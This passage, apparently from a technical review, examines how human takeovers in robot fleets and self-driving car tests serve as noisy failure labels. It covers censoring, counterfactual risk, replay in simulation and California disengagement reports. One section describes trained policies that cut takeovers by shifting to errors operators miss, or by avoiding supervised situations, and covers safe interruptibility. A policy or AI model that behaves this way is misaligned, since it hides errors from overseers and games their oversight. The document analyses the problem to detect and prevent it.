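The detector in *ARMADA*, called FLOAT, measures how far a run has strayed from the closest expert demonstration. Its accuracy averaged nearly 95% over four real tasks but varied between them. When the task was pouring marbles into a bowl, it flagged 98% of failed runs and wrongly flagged 9% of successful ones. When the task was hanging a mug, it flagged only 78% of failed runs and wrongly flagged 18% of successful ones.

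With these figures, the reliability of "no warning" depends on the task and how often the policy fails. If the policy fails half the time, about 2% of marble runs without a warning are failures, compared with 21% of mug runs. If it fails in 5% of runs, the figure for mugs drops to 1.4%. The absence of a warning is therefore least reliable early in training, when there are the most errors to find. Yu and colleagues also count a warning at any point in a failed run as a successful detection, and they show a case in which FLOAT did not respond until well after the failure began.

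A detector can share the policy's blind spots. FLOAT uses the policy's own features from the camera images. After training, many of the remaining failures came from misjudging a mug's orientation or how deeply the gripper held a cup. If the policy's image features barely capture these differences, FLOAT may miss them too.

Missed errors can also affect later versions of a detector. Sirius-Fleet trains a failure classifier on the steps before each takeover and updates it with the latest round's takeovers. After the first round, people watch only when the software alerts them, so a type of failure that triggers no alert produces no new labels. Liu and colleagues reduce this risk with a second detector for unfamiliar scenes, which needs no failure labels. But they loosen its threshold as takeovers become rarer, because they treat the takeover rate as a measure of policy performance. If takeovers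 fell because errors were going unnoticed, the detector would become more lenient even though it should be stricter.

### Logging attention and reviewing a sample

A fleet can record much of the missing information automatically. The log could show which robots were on the operator's screen, whether the operator was busy with another robot, and whether a detector triggered a request for help. It should also include the detector's score and threshold, and which controller was in charge at each step. An operator may still not notice a robot on the screen, so the screen record measures whether the operator could have seen an error more than whether they were paying attention. Eye tracking would measure attention more closely, although people can look straight at a fault and miss it.

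In the invented fleet where operators watch a quarter of the 2,000 stretches, such a log would split the uncorrected stretches into watched and unwatched groups. Of the 480 watched stretches, 5 (1%) contain an error, compared with 75 (5%) of the 1,500 unwatched ones. A method like EIL could use the watched stretches as examples of acceptable behaviour and leave the others unlabelled. The unwatched stretches would still be useful for reinforcement learning with an outcome label.

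Attention logs cannot reveal errors that operators looked at and missed. To find those, somebody has to review a random sample of uncorrected stretches. If a reviewer checked 400 of the fleet's 1,980, they would expect to find about 16 errors, a rate of 4% with a margin of error of about two percentage points. This would rule out the 1% rate of a fully watched fleet, but it could not distinguish 4% from 5%. At 30 seconds per stretch, the review would take a little over three hours.

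The sample would also provide an estimate of c. Sixteen errors in 400 stretches imply about 79 in all 1,980. Adding the 20 takeovers gives c = 20 / 99, or about 0.2. Four or five of the 16 errors would be weak grips, a much larger share than the 2 in 20 among the takeovers. Those counts are too small for a precise correction, but they suggest that operators are missing weak grips in particular.

The sample has to be random, or at least drawn with known probabilities that the analysis can correct for. If the fleet reviewed only the stretches with the highest detector scores, it would again miss the errors that the detector scores low. Reviewers can lose concentration, since 96% of the videos show nothing wrong. Short sessions would help, and mixing in recordings with known errors would show how often reviewers miss them. Some weak grips won't be visible on video, so somebody should inspect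 the crate or check the gripper's position readings for part of the sample.

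## Would the robot have failed if left alone?

Reviewing uncorrected stretches can reveal errors that operators missed, but not what would have happened without a takeover in the stretches where they intervened, because the takeover changed what happened next. In the bottle example, the operator took over at step 200 and gripped the bottle again, and it reached the crate. Without the operator, the bottle might have fallen a second later or the loose grip might have held all the way, and the log would look the same in either case.

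A takeover is necessary if the robot would otherwise have failed, and precautionary if it would have managed alone. Let Y⁰ be 1 if the robot fails when the operator does not act, and 0 if it succeeds. The missing quantity is

P(Y⁰ = 1 | x),

the chance of failure without the operator, given the situation x at the moment of the takeover. Statisticians call Y⁰ a counterfactual outcome, because it belongs to a course of events that did not happen. They would also say that the takeover censored it, meaning that the takeover cut the robot's run short before the outcome could appear.

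### Outcomes that a decision hides

Court records have the same gap. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) discusses the example of data on re-arrest before trial, which cover only the defendants whom a judge released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on such records estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), the chance of outcome Y for people with characteristics X whom the judge decided to release, rather than P(Y | X), the chance for all people with those characteristics. In a fleet, a model trained on the outcomes of uncorrected stretches estimates how often robots fail when an operator has chosen to leave them alone.

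In hospitals, the record continues after the decision, but treatment has changed the outcome. *Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions* (Dyagilev and Saria, 2015) considers high-risk patients who always get treatment in time and so never suffer the complication. A model trained to predict the complication gives their symptoms a low risk score. If another hospital then uses the score to decide whom to treat, it may leave patients with these symptoms untreated. A failure detector trained on final outcomes could likewise learn that a slipping bottle is safe, because operators always rescued it. If the fleet then used that detector to decide when to call an operator, it might not call one when a bottle slipped.

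Dyagilev and Saria instead ask clinicians which of two patient states is more severe and train the score on these comparisons, which depend less on treatment habits. Operators could compare video clips of robots in the same way. The method also penalises scores that change quickly, which suits sepsis because it develops slowly, but would work badly for fast events such as a bottle falling.

"The risk of failure" can mean several things when someone may intervene. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) separates four meanings and estimates each from the records of 2,045 Dutch dialysis patients, some of whom received a kidney transplant. The middle column below gives the estimates for a 50-year-old over ten years.

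| Meaning of risk | Dialysis patient | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Without any intervention | 59–62% die | Fails if nobody ever takes over |
| With interventions as usual | About 43% die | Fails with operators on duty |
| Before any intervention | About 34% die before a transplant | Fails before any takeover |
| Event or intervention | About 95% die or get a transplant | Fails or needs a takeover |

A fleet that records outcomes can get the last three risks from its log. These risks hold only while operators behave as they do now, so they would mislead a company deciding whether it could remove its operators. That company needs the first risk, which the log does not contain.

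Mistaking the risk of failure with operator intervention for the risk without it can also distort retraining. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure. Clinicians act on the warning, the patient's blood pressure stays up, and the warning looks like a false alarm. A robot failure detector has the same problem if operators act on its alerts. Retraining it on final outcomes would teach it not to alert in the cases where its alerts helped most.

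The same paper describes the opposite loop, in which doctors withhold a treatment from a group with poor predicted survival, more of the group die, and the prediction seems correct. Precautionary takeovers can create a similar loop. If operators always take over near glassware, the log will contain no examples of a robot handling glass successfully, and every method that treats takeovers as failures will keep rating the robot as incapable of it.

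### Estimating the chance of failure

A fleet can estimate the missing risk from stretches that operators happened to leave alone. In this invented log, someone has checked the outcome of every uncorrected stretch:

| Grip | Stretches | Takeovers | Left alone | Failures among those left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 9 |
| Loose | 100 | 80 | 20 | 15 |

Of the 920 stretches left alone, 24 failed, or 2.6%. This understates the risk because operators took over in most of the loose-grip stretches. Inverse probability weighting corrects for this by weighting each remaining stretch to also represent similar ones that a takeover interrupted. Each firm-grip stretch counts 1,000 / 900 = 1.11 times and each loose-grip stretch 100 / 20 = 5 times. Nine firm-grip and 15 loose-grip stretches failed, so an estimated 9 × 1.11 + 15 × 5 = 85 of all 1,100 stretches would have failed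 without operators, or 7.7%. At the same failure rates, about 60 of the 80 loose-grip takeovers and one of the 100 firm-grip takeovers were necessary, or 34% of all takeovers.

Van Geloven and colleagues list three assumptions behind such estimates:

- **Exchangeability:** among stretches that look alike in the log, the operator's decision is unrelated to what would have happened without it.
- **Consistency:** a robot that an operator happens to leave alone behaves as it would if there were no operators.
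- **Positivity:** every kind of situation sometimes goes uncorrected.

Consistency is the easiest to accept, because most policies get no information about whether anyone is watching. Exchangeability is harder to accept because, in the example, operators may have left alone the 20 loose grips that looked least likely to slip, in which case more than 75% of the others would have failed. It is more plausible for fleets than for hospitals when a remote operator sees only the robot's camera images, because that operator has little information that the log lacks, while a doctor at the bedside notices much that never enters the record. The model still has to extract from the images whatever the operator noticed, and an operator standing beside the robot may also notice things the images don't capture, such as the sound of the bottle scraping.

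If exchangeability fails, the data still bound the failure rate without operators. It would be 24 / 1,100 = 2.2% if none of the 180 takeovers was necessary, and 204 / 1,100 = 18.5% if all of them were. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) takes this approach to a related problem. It derives a range when the decision-maker saw more than the records contain, and an exact answer only under stronger assumptions.

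Positivity, the assumption that every outcome has a fair chance of being observed, may be the hardest to meet. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* points out that it is unreasonable to expect this when the people whose decisions hide the outcomes are trying to predict those same outcomes. Good operators take over most often in the most dangerous situations, so the data contains the least evidence of what the robot would have done there. If operators had taken over from all 100 loose grips, no weighting could have recovered the risk of a loose grip.

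The 5-to-1 weight also assumes that the operator decides only once whether to take over, but a real operator decides again at every moment. The weight then has to be one divided by the chance that the operator would leave the robot uncorrected for the whole stretch. If operators have a 50% chance per second of taking over when a bottle slips, a slip that goes uncorrected for six seconds gets a weight of 2⁶ = 64, and one such bottle can change the whole estimate. A simpler method discards everything after the takeover and uses no such weights. Van Geloven and colleagues warn that this works only if nothing that happened after the start both prompted the decision and predicted the outcome. Takeovers violate this condition because operators respond to what they see.

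Differences between operators can help estimate how many takeovers were necessary. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that a case whose outcome one person hides might have been assigned to someone who would have revealed it. This requires cases to be assigned almost at random. Suppose the fleet had randomly divided the work between the strict operator A and the lenient operator B from the earlier example. A took over 280 times and left 10 errors uncorrected, while B took over 69 times and left 50. If A would also have taken over wherever B did, A's 211 additional takeovers prevented 40 errors, so about 19% of them were necessary. The calculation doesn't cover situations in which both would have taken over.

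Agreement between operators could also substitute for the outcome. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) combines observed outcomes with the decisions on which experts consistently agree. In its simulations, the combination did best in every case except the method's known failure mode. However, operators may agree because they are all cautious, not because they all know what the robot would have done. If every operator takes over near glass, they agree whether or not the robot would have broken any.

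### Value functions trained on rescued episodes

Sirius is an example of how censoring affects reinforcement learning. Every deployment episode in its logs ended in success because operators rescued the failing ones. Liu and colleagues trained a baseline on these logs with Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), an offline method that estimates how good each action was and copies the better ones with more weight. The baseline's policies did much worse than Sirius's.

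Liu and colleagues explain that values are hard to learn from data that cover a narrow range of states and actions, and that these data contained only successes. In the bottle example, a reward of 1 for success and γ = 0.99 give step 199 a value of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37, whether the bottle was about to fall or would have held. The value function can reflect the extra time the slip and rescue took, but not the chance that the slip would have ended in failure.

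This explanation is plausible, but there are two others based on the rewards, the first of which is discounting. The nut task has a time limit of 400 steps, and a success that far ahead is discounted to only 0.018, so the early steps would have received a weak signal even if the log had included failures.

The second concerns the bonus for operator steps in the version of IQL that Liu and colleagues used for the comparison. The reward was 1 for success, 0.25 for every step under the operator's control and −0.25 for every pre-takeover step. On the bottle episode, the 40 operator steps outweigh the 15 penalised ones, and the off-centre grip at step 170 gets a value of about 3.4. A firm grip in an episode that finishes at the same time without help gets 0.27. A value function trained on these two episodes would rate the off-centre grip higher, which is the problem Teegavarapu and colleagues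 designed their second critic to prevent. The bonus cannot be the whole explanation, since IQL did even worse with only the success reward. A run with the penalties but without the bonus would help show how much harm the bonus did.

A value function trained on final outcomes, such as RECAP's, estimates how well the robot and operator do together. A state from which the robot would usually fail alone can still have a high value because the operator usually takes over. Q-OIL looks ahead using the policy's own next action, to estimate how well the robot would do alone. But at step 200 the log contains only the operator's action, so the value of the policy's action there must be extrapolated from other episodes.

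Counting every takeover as a failure makes the opposite mistake of overcounting failures. In the log with firm and loose grips, it would count 180 failures, although only about 61 takeovers were necessary. Scaling each takeover's penalty by the estimated chance that the robot would have failed without it would be more accurate, provided the estimate is good.

The software also has to decide whether a takeover ends the episode. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, studied emergency stops, after which the robot's run does not continue. If e is 1 at a stop and 0 otherwise, the training target for a stopped step can be either

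−e, or −e + γV(s′).

Training can treat a stop as a true ending with no value after it, or as an interruption, keeping the estimated value of the next state s′. When Pronovost and colleagues treated stops as endings and set the penalty for a stop to zero, the policy still learned to avoid stops because each one removed all later reward, and its success rate collapsed. Treating stops as endings would have the reverse effect under a scheme that gives a reward of −1 for every step, as RECAP's does. A takeover would remove the remaining negative rewards, which would encourage the policy to seek takeovers.

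### When takeovers fall faster than errors

Companies like to compare policy versions by their takeover rates, and this comparison depends on the same missing outcome. Suppose a new policy makes errors in 8% of stretches instead of 10%. Operators have come to trust the robots and now catch 60% of errors instead of 90%. If nobody takes over unnecessarily, 1,000 stretches look like this:

| | Old policy | New policy |
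|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 80 |
| Takeovers | 90 | 48 |
| Errors that nobody corrected | 10 | 32 |

Takeovers fall by 47%, although the policy has improved by only 20%. If operators had stayed as alert as before, there would have been 72 takeovers. The number of uncorrected errors has more than tripled. A method that treats uncorrected stretches as acceptable will learn from all of those errors.

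This is confounding, because the operators' trust changed along with the policy version, and trust can change the takeover rate independently of the robot's quality. Zhu and colleagues assumed in their experiments that growing trust delays takeovers, but in the shape-sorting study people stepped in sooner with the more skilled robot. Trust therefore may not always bias the comparison in the same direction.

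Sites and tasks can confound the comparison even if every operator is perfectly consistent. In the next invented fleet, the company introduced the new policy mainly at its easier site:

| | Old policy's share of work | Old policy's takeover rate | New policy's share of work | New policy's takeover rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy site | 20% | 2% | 80% | 3% |
| Hard site | 80% | 12% | 20% | 15% |
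| Whole fleet | 100% | 10% | 100% | 5.4% |

The new policy needs more takeovers than the old one at both sites, yet its overall takeover rate is little more than half as high. Comparing the versions site by site shows that the overall rate is misleading. Where possible, the company should also run both versions on the same tasks in the same weeks and assign them to robots at random. Operators should not know which version they are watching, because knowing could change how strict they are.

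These precautions make takeover rates comparable, but they are not enough for training data. *Ground(less) Truth* notes that groups for whom past decision-makers intervened more often can be over- or under-represented in the outcome data. A site with cautious operators will contribute many takeovers and few observed failures. A failure model trained on the pooled outcomes may predict a low failure risk there, even if the site's work is the hardest in the fleet.

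Old logs also have limited value for judging a new policy. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes the general problem that evaluation data come from the decision system the new one is supposed to improve. The logged takeovers happened in situations the old policy got into, and the new policy may get into different ones.

### Learning to avoid takeovers

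A policy trained to reduce takeovers can succeed either by doing the job better or by switching to behaviour that operators do not notice or do not mind.

The second route requires no intention to deceive. In the earlier example with dropped bottles and weak grips, operators who were watching caught 96% of the drops and 32% of the weak grips. If each takeover carries a penalty of 1, the expected penalty is 0.96 for a drop and 0.32 for a weak grip. Replacing one drop with two weak grips doubles the number of errors but lowers the expected penalty from 0.96 to 0.64. Training will favour this change, and the lower takeover rate will look like progress.

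The best-known theory on this subject addresses a somewhat different problem: how to keep a learning agent from becoming biased for or against interruptions. In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong defined an agent as safely interruptible if interruptions do not change what it eventually learns to do when it is not interrupted. They proved that Q-learning can have this property with enough exploration, because its update uses the estimated value of the best next action rather than the one the interruption forced. Sarsa, a related algorithm, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, so it needs a small change to qualify.

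That result assumes a task reward that does not depend on the interruptions. It does not apply to RLIF, where the reward penalizes takeovers and nothing else. Fleets also rarely explore enough to meet the conditions of the proof.

Pronovost and colleagues analyse that objective directly. They describe a policy by d(s, a), the share of time it spends in state s taking action a, with later steps counting for less. If φ(s, a) is the chance of a takeover there, the policy's takeover rate is the average

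I(d) = E_{(s,a)∼d}[φ(s, a)].

Because this average is linear in d, the policies with the lowest takeover rate form a flat face of the set of all possible policies. If the supervisor interrupts every action that differs from the best one, this face is a single point, and a policy that avoids takeovers also solves the task. But when the supervisor interrupts only one particular mistake, the face contains a huge number of policies, many of them useless.

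They demonstrated this with a simulated spacecraft that had to land. An automatic supervisor stopped it whenever it descended too fast near the ground. RLIF's policy learned to avoid the stops by staying away from the ground. On a simulated running robot, RLIF's policy bounced up and down and moved forward slowly.

Their own method, RIFT, starts from a policy π₀ that already has some skill and penalises departures from it. It maximises

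E Σ_t γ^t [ −φ(s_t, a_t) − ω KL(π(s_t) ‖ π₀(s_t)) ],

where ω is a small weight and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old policy. In effect, the old policy chooses among the many ways of avoiding takeovers. In one set of tests, RIFT succeeded in 99% of runs and RLIF in 62%. When the stops came 32 steps late, RIFT still reached 99% and RLIF fell to 1%. But RIFT needs a starting policy that contains information about the task. When Pronovost and colleagues gave it one that had learned only to avoid stops, RIFT hardly improved it.

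RIFT's policies also adapted their behaviour to the supervisor. When the team widened the stopping rule so that it would have interrupted an expert's normal landing, the policies descended more slowly than the expert and circled back for a second attempt if the first failed. This adaptation was harmless, though it might slow down a real fleet.

The policies in these experiments exploited a stopping rule, but their supervisors were programs with fixed rules, so the experiments don't show that a robot will learn to exploit a person's inattention. The risk of hidden errors in a fleet is still an inference from how the objective works, supported by simulation. Whoever runs the fleet can check for such errors by measuring results that don't depend on the operator noticing a problem, such as the number of intact bottles in each crate, and seeing whether they improve as the takeover rate falls.

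### Replaying the takeover without the operator

A simulator can supply the missing outcome by restoring the exact moment of the takeover, leaving the policy in control and recording whether the robot fails. Repeating this many times with small random disturbances gives an estimate of P(Y⁰ = 1 | x).

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind to test whether failure detectors' alarms are worth acting on. They ran two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on simulated tasks and saved the complete state of the simulator and policy every 8 or 10 steps. From each saved point they tested, the policy either continued or first carried out a scripted recovery, in which the arm stopped, put down anything it was holding and drew back. They ran 128,340 of these continuations. No human operators took part, but the runs in which the policy just continued are what a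 replay of a takeover requires.

OpenVLA-OFT failed in 66 of 481 runs on altered versions of the tasks. A saved point counted as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the success rate from there was at least 50%. Only 14 of the 66 failed runs had a recoverable point when the policy simply continued, and in those 14 the last such point came at a median of step 44 out of 220. Most of the failed runs were therefore in trouble from the start or very soon after. A takeover at step 150 would have been necessary, but the 15 steps before it would not have included the cause.

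With the scripted recovery, 33 of the 66 failures had a recoverable point. But on deliberately weakened versions of the policy, the same script made results worse. In one group, it reduced the number of failures with a recoverable point from 50 to 43 out of 51. So even when a robot is likely to fail alone, whether a takeover helps depends on what the person does next.

The answer also depends on what "left alone" means. One test gave π0.5 a fresh time allowance at each saved point instead of the time remaining in the original run. For 29 of 55 failures, this changed the conclusion about whether a recoverable point existed. Anyone replaying a fleet's takeovers has to set the time limit, policy version and definition of failure in advance.

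A replay is only as reliable as the restored state, and even in a simulator, where every variable is available, differences from the original run can be easy to miss. In 3,000 checks, the restored runs reproduced the recorded joint movements exactly. But a stricter test found that in some tasks with artificial sensor noise, the restored policy was not receiving the same images as before. The team corrected this and repeated the affected runs.

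On real robots, many of the variables are unavailable. Whether the bottle would have fallen depends on its weight, its surface friction and the exact position of the fingers, but the log described earlier contains only images and joint positions. *WhatIf* (2026) infers a range of physical conditions that fit a recorded episode, then simulates other robot actions under them. It calculates a "regret", the expected improvement from the best alternative action. A positive regret means that the robot chose badly, and zero means that no action could have avoided the failure in that situation. To assess a takeover, the simulation would instead have to run the actions the policy would have taken next. The first half of a slip may fit both a friction level at which the bottle falls and one at which it stays in the grip, so the result could be a probability of failure near one half.

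A simulator that learns its physics from fleet logs may also reproduce the censoring it was meant to remove. If operators always rescue slipping bottles, the logs contain few falls, and the simulator may predict that slipping bottles stay in the gripper. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues avoided this problem by using a physics engine, but all 262 failures in their data were runs that exceeded the time limit, so their results do not show how well replay would predict breakages or collisions on hardware.

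### Leaving robots unsupervised at random

The most direct evidence comes from letting some robots continue without a takeover, even if they fail. Where failure is harmless, operators can randomly select stretches of operation, let them run without takeovers, and record how they end. Random selection makes the supervised and unsupervised stretches comparable in site, task and policy version. By design, it also satisfies exchangeability, because which stretches go unsupervised is random, and positivity, because every kind of situation has a known chance of being selected.

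Several of the teams described earlier also ran robots without takeovers, but only to measure or improve the policy. Judging takeovers also requires a record of when an operator would have stepped in. Operators could watch a random share of stretches of operation and press the takeover button as usual, while the software records each press but leaves the policy in control. The team could then see whether the robot failed after each press.

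Withheld takeovers are an efficient source of evidence. If 34 out of 100 end in failure, about a third of the fleet's takeovers are necessary, with a margin of error of nine percentage points. Measuring a 5% failure rate to within one percentage point would take about 1,800 ordinary unsupervised stretches. Those stretches are still useful because they include failures in which no operator would have taken over.

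Operators who know that the takeover button sometimes does nothing might press it earlier or pay less attention. Withholding only a small share of takeovers could reduce this effect, but operators should still be told about the test and have a separate emergency stop that always works. Even with these precautions, the method is unsuitable near people or anything the robot could badly damage. Results from plastic bottles may not apply to glass ones, since operators are probably more cautious with glass and the robot's grip may differ.

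Medicine has a less intrusive trial design for similar questions. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend randomly assigning whole hospitals or wards to work with or without a prediction model. They add that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. A fleet can run a trial much faster, because a robot may complete hundreds of stretches in a day. But the fleet's policies also change faster, and each major update could alter the share of takeovers that are necessary.

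Replay and random withholding work best together. Engineers can replay each withheld takeover in the simulator and compare its prediction with what happened on the real robot. If the simulator predicts failure in 80 of the 100 cases and only 34 fail, it overpredicts failure too much to be used for judging takeovers on that task. If the predictions match, engineers have some reason to trust the simulator with glass bottles too, provided it can model how glass differs from plastic.

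## What do road-test disengagement records show about these labels?

Withholding takeovers on public roads would be too dangerous. But companies that test self-driving cars in California have had to report disengagements since 2014, and their filings are the longest public record of takeovers. The filings contain no camera images or control signals, so nobody can train a policy on them directly. Training requires the cars' own logs, which carmakers and researchers collect separately. The filings do show what happens when companies have to decide which takeovers count as safety problems.

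### What companies had to report

Until 2026, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement by why autonomous mode ended. An exit from autonomous mode counted as a disengagement if the technology had failed, or if safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. In a car without a driver, an exit counted if it was needed for the safety of the car, its occupants or the public.

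Each company filed an annual report listing the miles each car drove autonomously each month. The report also gave the type of road where the disengagements occurred, their causes in plain language, and whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger initiated them.

This definition left companies a lot of discretion. Suppose a test driver brakes because the car seems slow to react to a cyclist. Whether safety required the takeover depends on what the car would have done if the driver hadn't braked, which nobody can observe. One company could decide that the car would have stopped in time and leave the event out of its report, while another could report an identical event.

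The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which collects the reports, has described the old rule more broadly than the rule's text does. In its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules, the DMV writes that companies had to report any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions". A company that followed this description would have reported more disengagements than one that followed the text, even with identical cars and drivers.

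### The 2026 rules

In April 2026, the DMV announced regulations that abolish disengagement reports (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). Companies had argued that disengagements often happen for discretionary or routine reasons and need not indicate a failure. The DMV accepted this and no longer considers disengagements the most meaningful measure of safety. In 2020, the trade magazine FenderBender had already reported, in *Self-Driving Car Startups Question Data Mandate*, that developers considered the figures a poor measure of technical progress.

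The new regulations in the DMV's *Order to Adopt* require a report when a test driver takes over in response to a system failure, meaning a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The requirement begins 120 days after the regulations take effect.

| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| What companies report | Technology failures, and takeovers that safety required | Takeovers in response to a malfunction |
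| How often | Yearly | Monthly |
| Cause | Free description | Fixed categories and a description |
| Time and place | Type of road | Date, time and coordinates |
| Who initiated it | Listed | Not listed |

Companies must report these failures regardless of what a simulation predicts would have happened. The old rule had no such clause, so a company could have used simulated replay to decide whether a takeover had been necessary.

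The new rule still lets companies decide what counts as a malfunction. If the software runs normally but pulls out into too small a gap, a company could report this as degraded performance or leave it out as a poor decision by a working system. The new records will probably contain fewer precautionary takeovers, but they may also omit driving errors that no component failure explains.

Companies must now also report hard braking by the automated system on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. An event counts if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second, with a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. Unlike the old filings, these reports provide some evidence about stretches in which nobody took over. But takeovers also keep some events out of this record, because if the driver brakes first, there is no hard braking by the system to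 report.

### What the filings contain

Published disengagement counts depend heavily on what the researchers included. *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (2021) describes an analysis of 5,328 disengagement reports and 42 crash reports from 2014 to 2017, covering over a million miles. *Safety Challenges and Analysis of Autonomous Electric Vehicle Development* (2023) gives 621 disengagement reports and 3.7 million miles for 2014 to 2018. The second count covers a longer period but includes about an eighth as many disengagement reports, so the two analyses must have counted different things or used different parts of the filings.

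Rates differ even more between companies. The car-parts maker Delphi reported 178 disengagements in 3,125 miles, or one every 18 miles, according to a filing cited by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives the lowest rate in 2019 as 76 per million miles, or one every 13,000 miles. The filings can't show how much of this 750-fold difference came from better cars. Easier routes, stricter or more lenient drivers and different reporting habits could all contribute. A company testing a new component will also have more disengagements than one testing a finished system.

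The DMV warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), its release on the year to November 2025, that the disengagement reports are not designed for comparing companies. The reports leave out tests on private roads and in other states, and all driving under a deployment permit, which covers cars that have moved beyond testing. A company's record can therefore change because it moved its best cars out of the test programme.

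The stated causes are also hard to use as labels. Across the studies reviewed in *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021), problems with the system's perception, planning and decisions caused more than half of disengagements. But the DMV had no standard categories, so each research team made up its own. Delphi's reasons included construction zones, poor lane markings, cyclists, emergency vehicles and failure to detect a traffic light. Only the last is clearly an error by the car. The others describe its surroundings, and a cautious driver might take over there even if the car was driving well.

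### Who ended autonomous control?

Anyone who uses the filings to study takeovers needs to separate the disengagements that drivers initiated from those that the car initiated, but published estimates of the split vary widely:

- People initiated about half of Waymo's disengagements from 2014 to 2016, according to *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*.
- The same review puts the human share at 25% in a later sample, which Boggs and colleagues analysed.
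- A study described in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) found that test drivers initiated 80%, because they felt uncomfortable with a manoeuvre or took over as a precaution.

Different companies and years may explain part of this range. The 25% figure is also doubtful, because *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* appears to describe the same analysis but reports that the analysis found people initiated disengagements more often than the system did.

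The 80% figure is the most worrying for the implicit label, because it suggests that many test drivers took over from cars that might have managed alone. But some of these takeovers may still have been necessary, since a driver may feel uncomfortable because the car is about to make a mistake.

*Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* cites a finding that car-initiated disengagements fell over time while the rate of driver-initiated ones stayed high. The researchers attributed this to a lack of trust. Another possible explanation is that drivers kept catching errors that the car's fault detector missed, and the filings don't contain enough information to determine which explanation is correct.

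Reports from 2015 to 2017 included a reaction time, measured from the moment the car alerted the driver to a failure. It therefore doesn't measure how late drivers were when they noticed a problem themselves.

### Do disengagements predict collisions?

The filings are a poor test of whether companies with many disengagements also have many collisions, as one might expect if takeovers mark dangerous driving. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* cites a study that found a strong correlation between autonomous miles and accidents, but more driving leads to more accidents whether or not takeovers mark dangerous driving.

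*Safety Challenges and Analysis of Autonomous Electric Vehicle Development* attributes 46% of 128 collision reports to GM Cruise, 22% to Waymo, 17% to Google (where Waymo began), and 5% to Zoox. These shares do not account for how far each company drove or how busy its streets were, so they do not show whose cars were more dangerous.

Even a well-controlled comparison of disengagement and collision rates would be hard to interpret, because a successful takeover prevents the collision that it would otherwise predict. A company with many disengagements may also have many collisions if its cars are bad, or few if its drivers are very cautious. The correlation across companies could therefore be positive, negative or close to zero, and it would not show how often a takeover marks an error.

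### From a company's rate to a single takeover

Suppose two companies each report 100 disengagements in 100,000 miles, but 80 of the takeovers were necessary at the first company and only 20 at the second. A policy trained to treat every takeover as a failure would get four times as many correct failure labels from the first company's logs. Company totals don't show what share of a fleet's takeovers were necessary, or which ones.

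Disengagements are so rare that takeovers can label very little of the driving. At 76 disengagements per million miles and a speed of 30 miles per hour, a method that marks the six seconds before each disengagement as bad would mark about four of the million miles. Nearly all the rest would count as acceptable because nobody stepped in.

Comparing one company's disengagement rate over time avoids some of the differences between companies. But *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* notes that the rate can still fall as trust in the system grows, even if the system hasn't changed.

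### Takeovers for convenience, comfort and courtesy

The California reports do not cover assistance systems that require constant supervision, such as Tesla's Autopilot. The people supervising these systems are mostly ordinary drivers, who take over for many reasons besides system error. They may want to leave the motorway, stop for coffee, drive faster or let another car in.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 vehicle models. To isolate takeovers during ordinary lane keeping and car following, they used software to flag turns, lane changes and stops at lights or signs, and reviewers then checked the video and vehicle signals. This left 6,206 takeovers, or 38%. The rest were planned manoeuvres or had unclear context.

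Treating every takeover in the full dataset as an error would therefore mislabel many deliberate turns and lane changes. Filtering them out only partly solves the problem. A driver who slows down to let someone merge stays in the lane, so that takeover could pass the filter. The filter also removes stops at red lights, which the assistance system was not built to handle. Those takeovers may be useful failure labels for a policy that is supposed to handle red lights.

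In 65.6% of takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system disengaged, so the control flag still showed autonomous driving during the driver's first inputs. A method like RLIF, which penalises the last step before the switch to manual control, could therefore penalise the driver's own correction. If the logs include pedal and steering inputs, engineers can move the start of the takeover to the driver's first action.

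Wang and Zhou found that the danger of a collision often peaked after the system disengaged. They examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing in on a vehicle ahead at disengagement. In 78.5% of them, the minimum time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. A filter that keeps only takeovers preceded by a near miss would discard some in which the driver prevented a near miss.

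One result suggests that drivers take over in response to the car's behaviour. Wang and Zhou fitted a model of human braking to 822 takeovers and applied it to the assisted driving that preceded them. Disengagement was more likely when the car closed in on the vehicle ahead faster, relative to the remaining gap, than the model predicted for a human driver. This association does not prove that the car would have crashed, and it covers only car following.

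### What Tesla has said about customer takeovers

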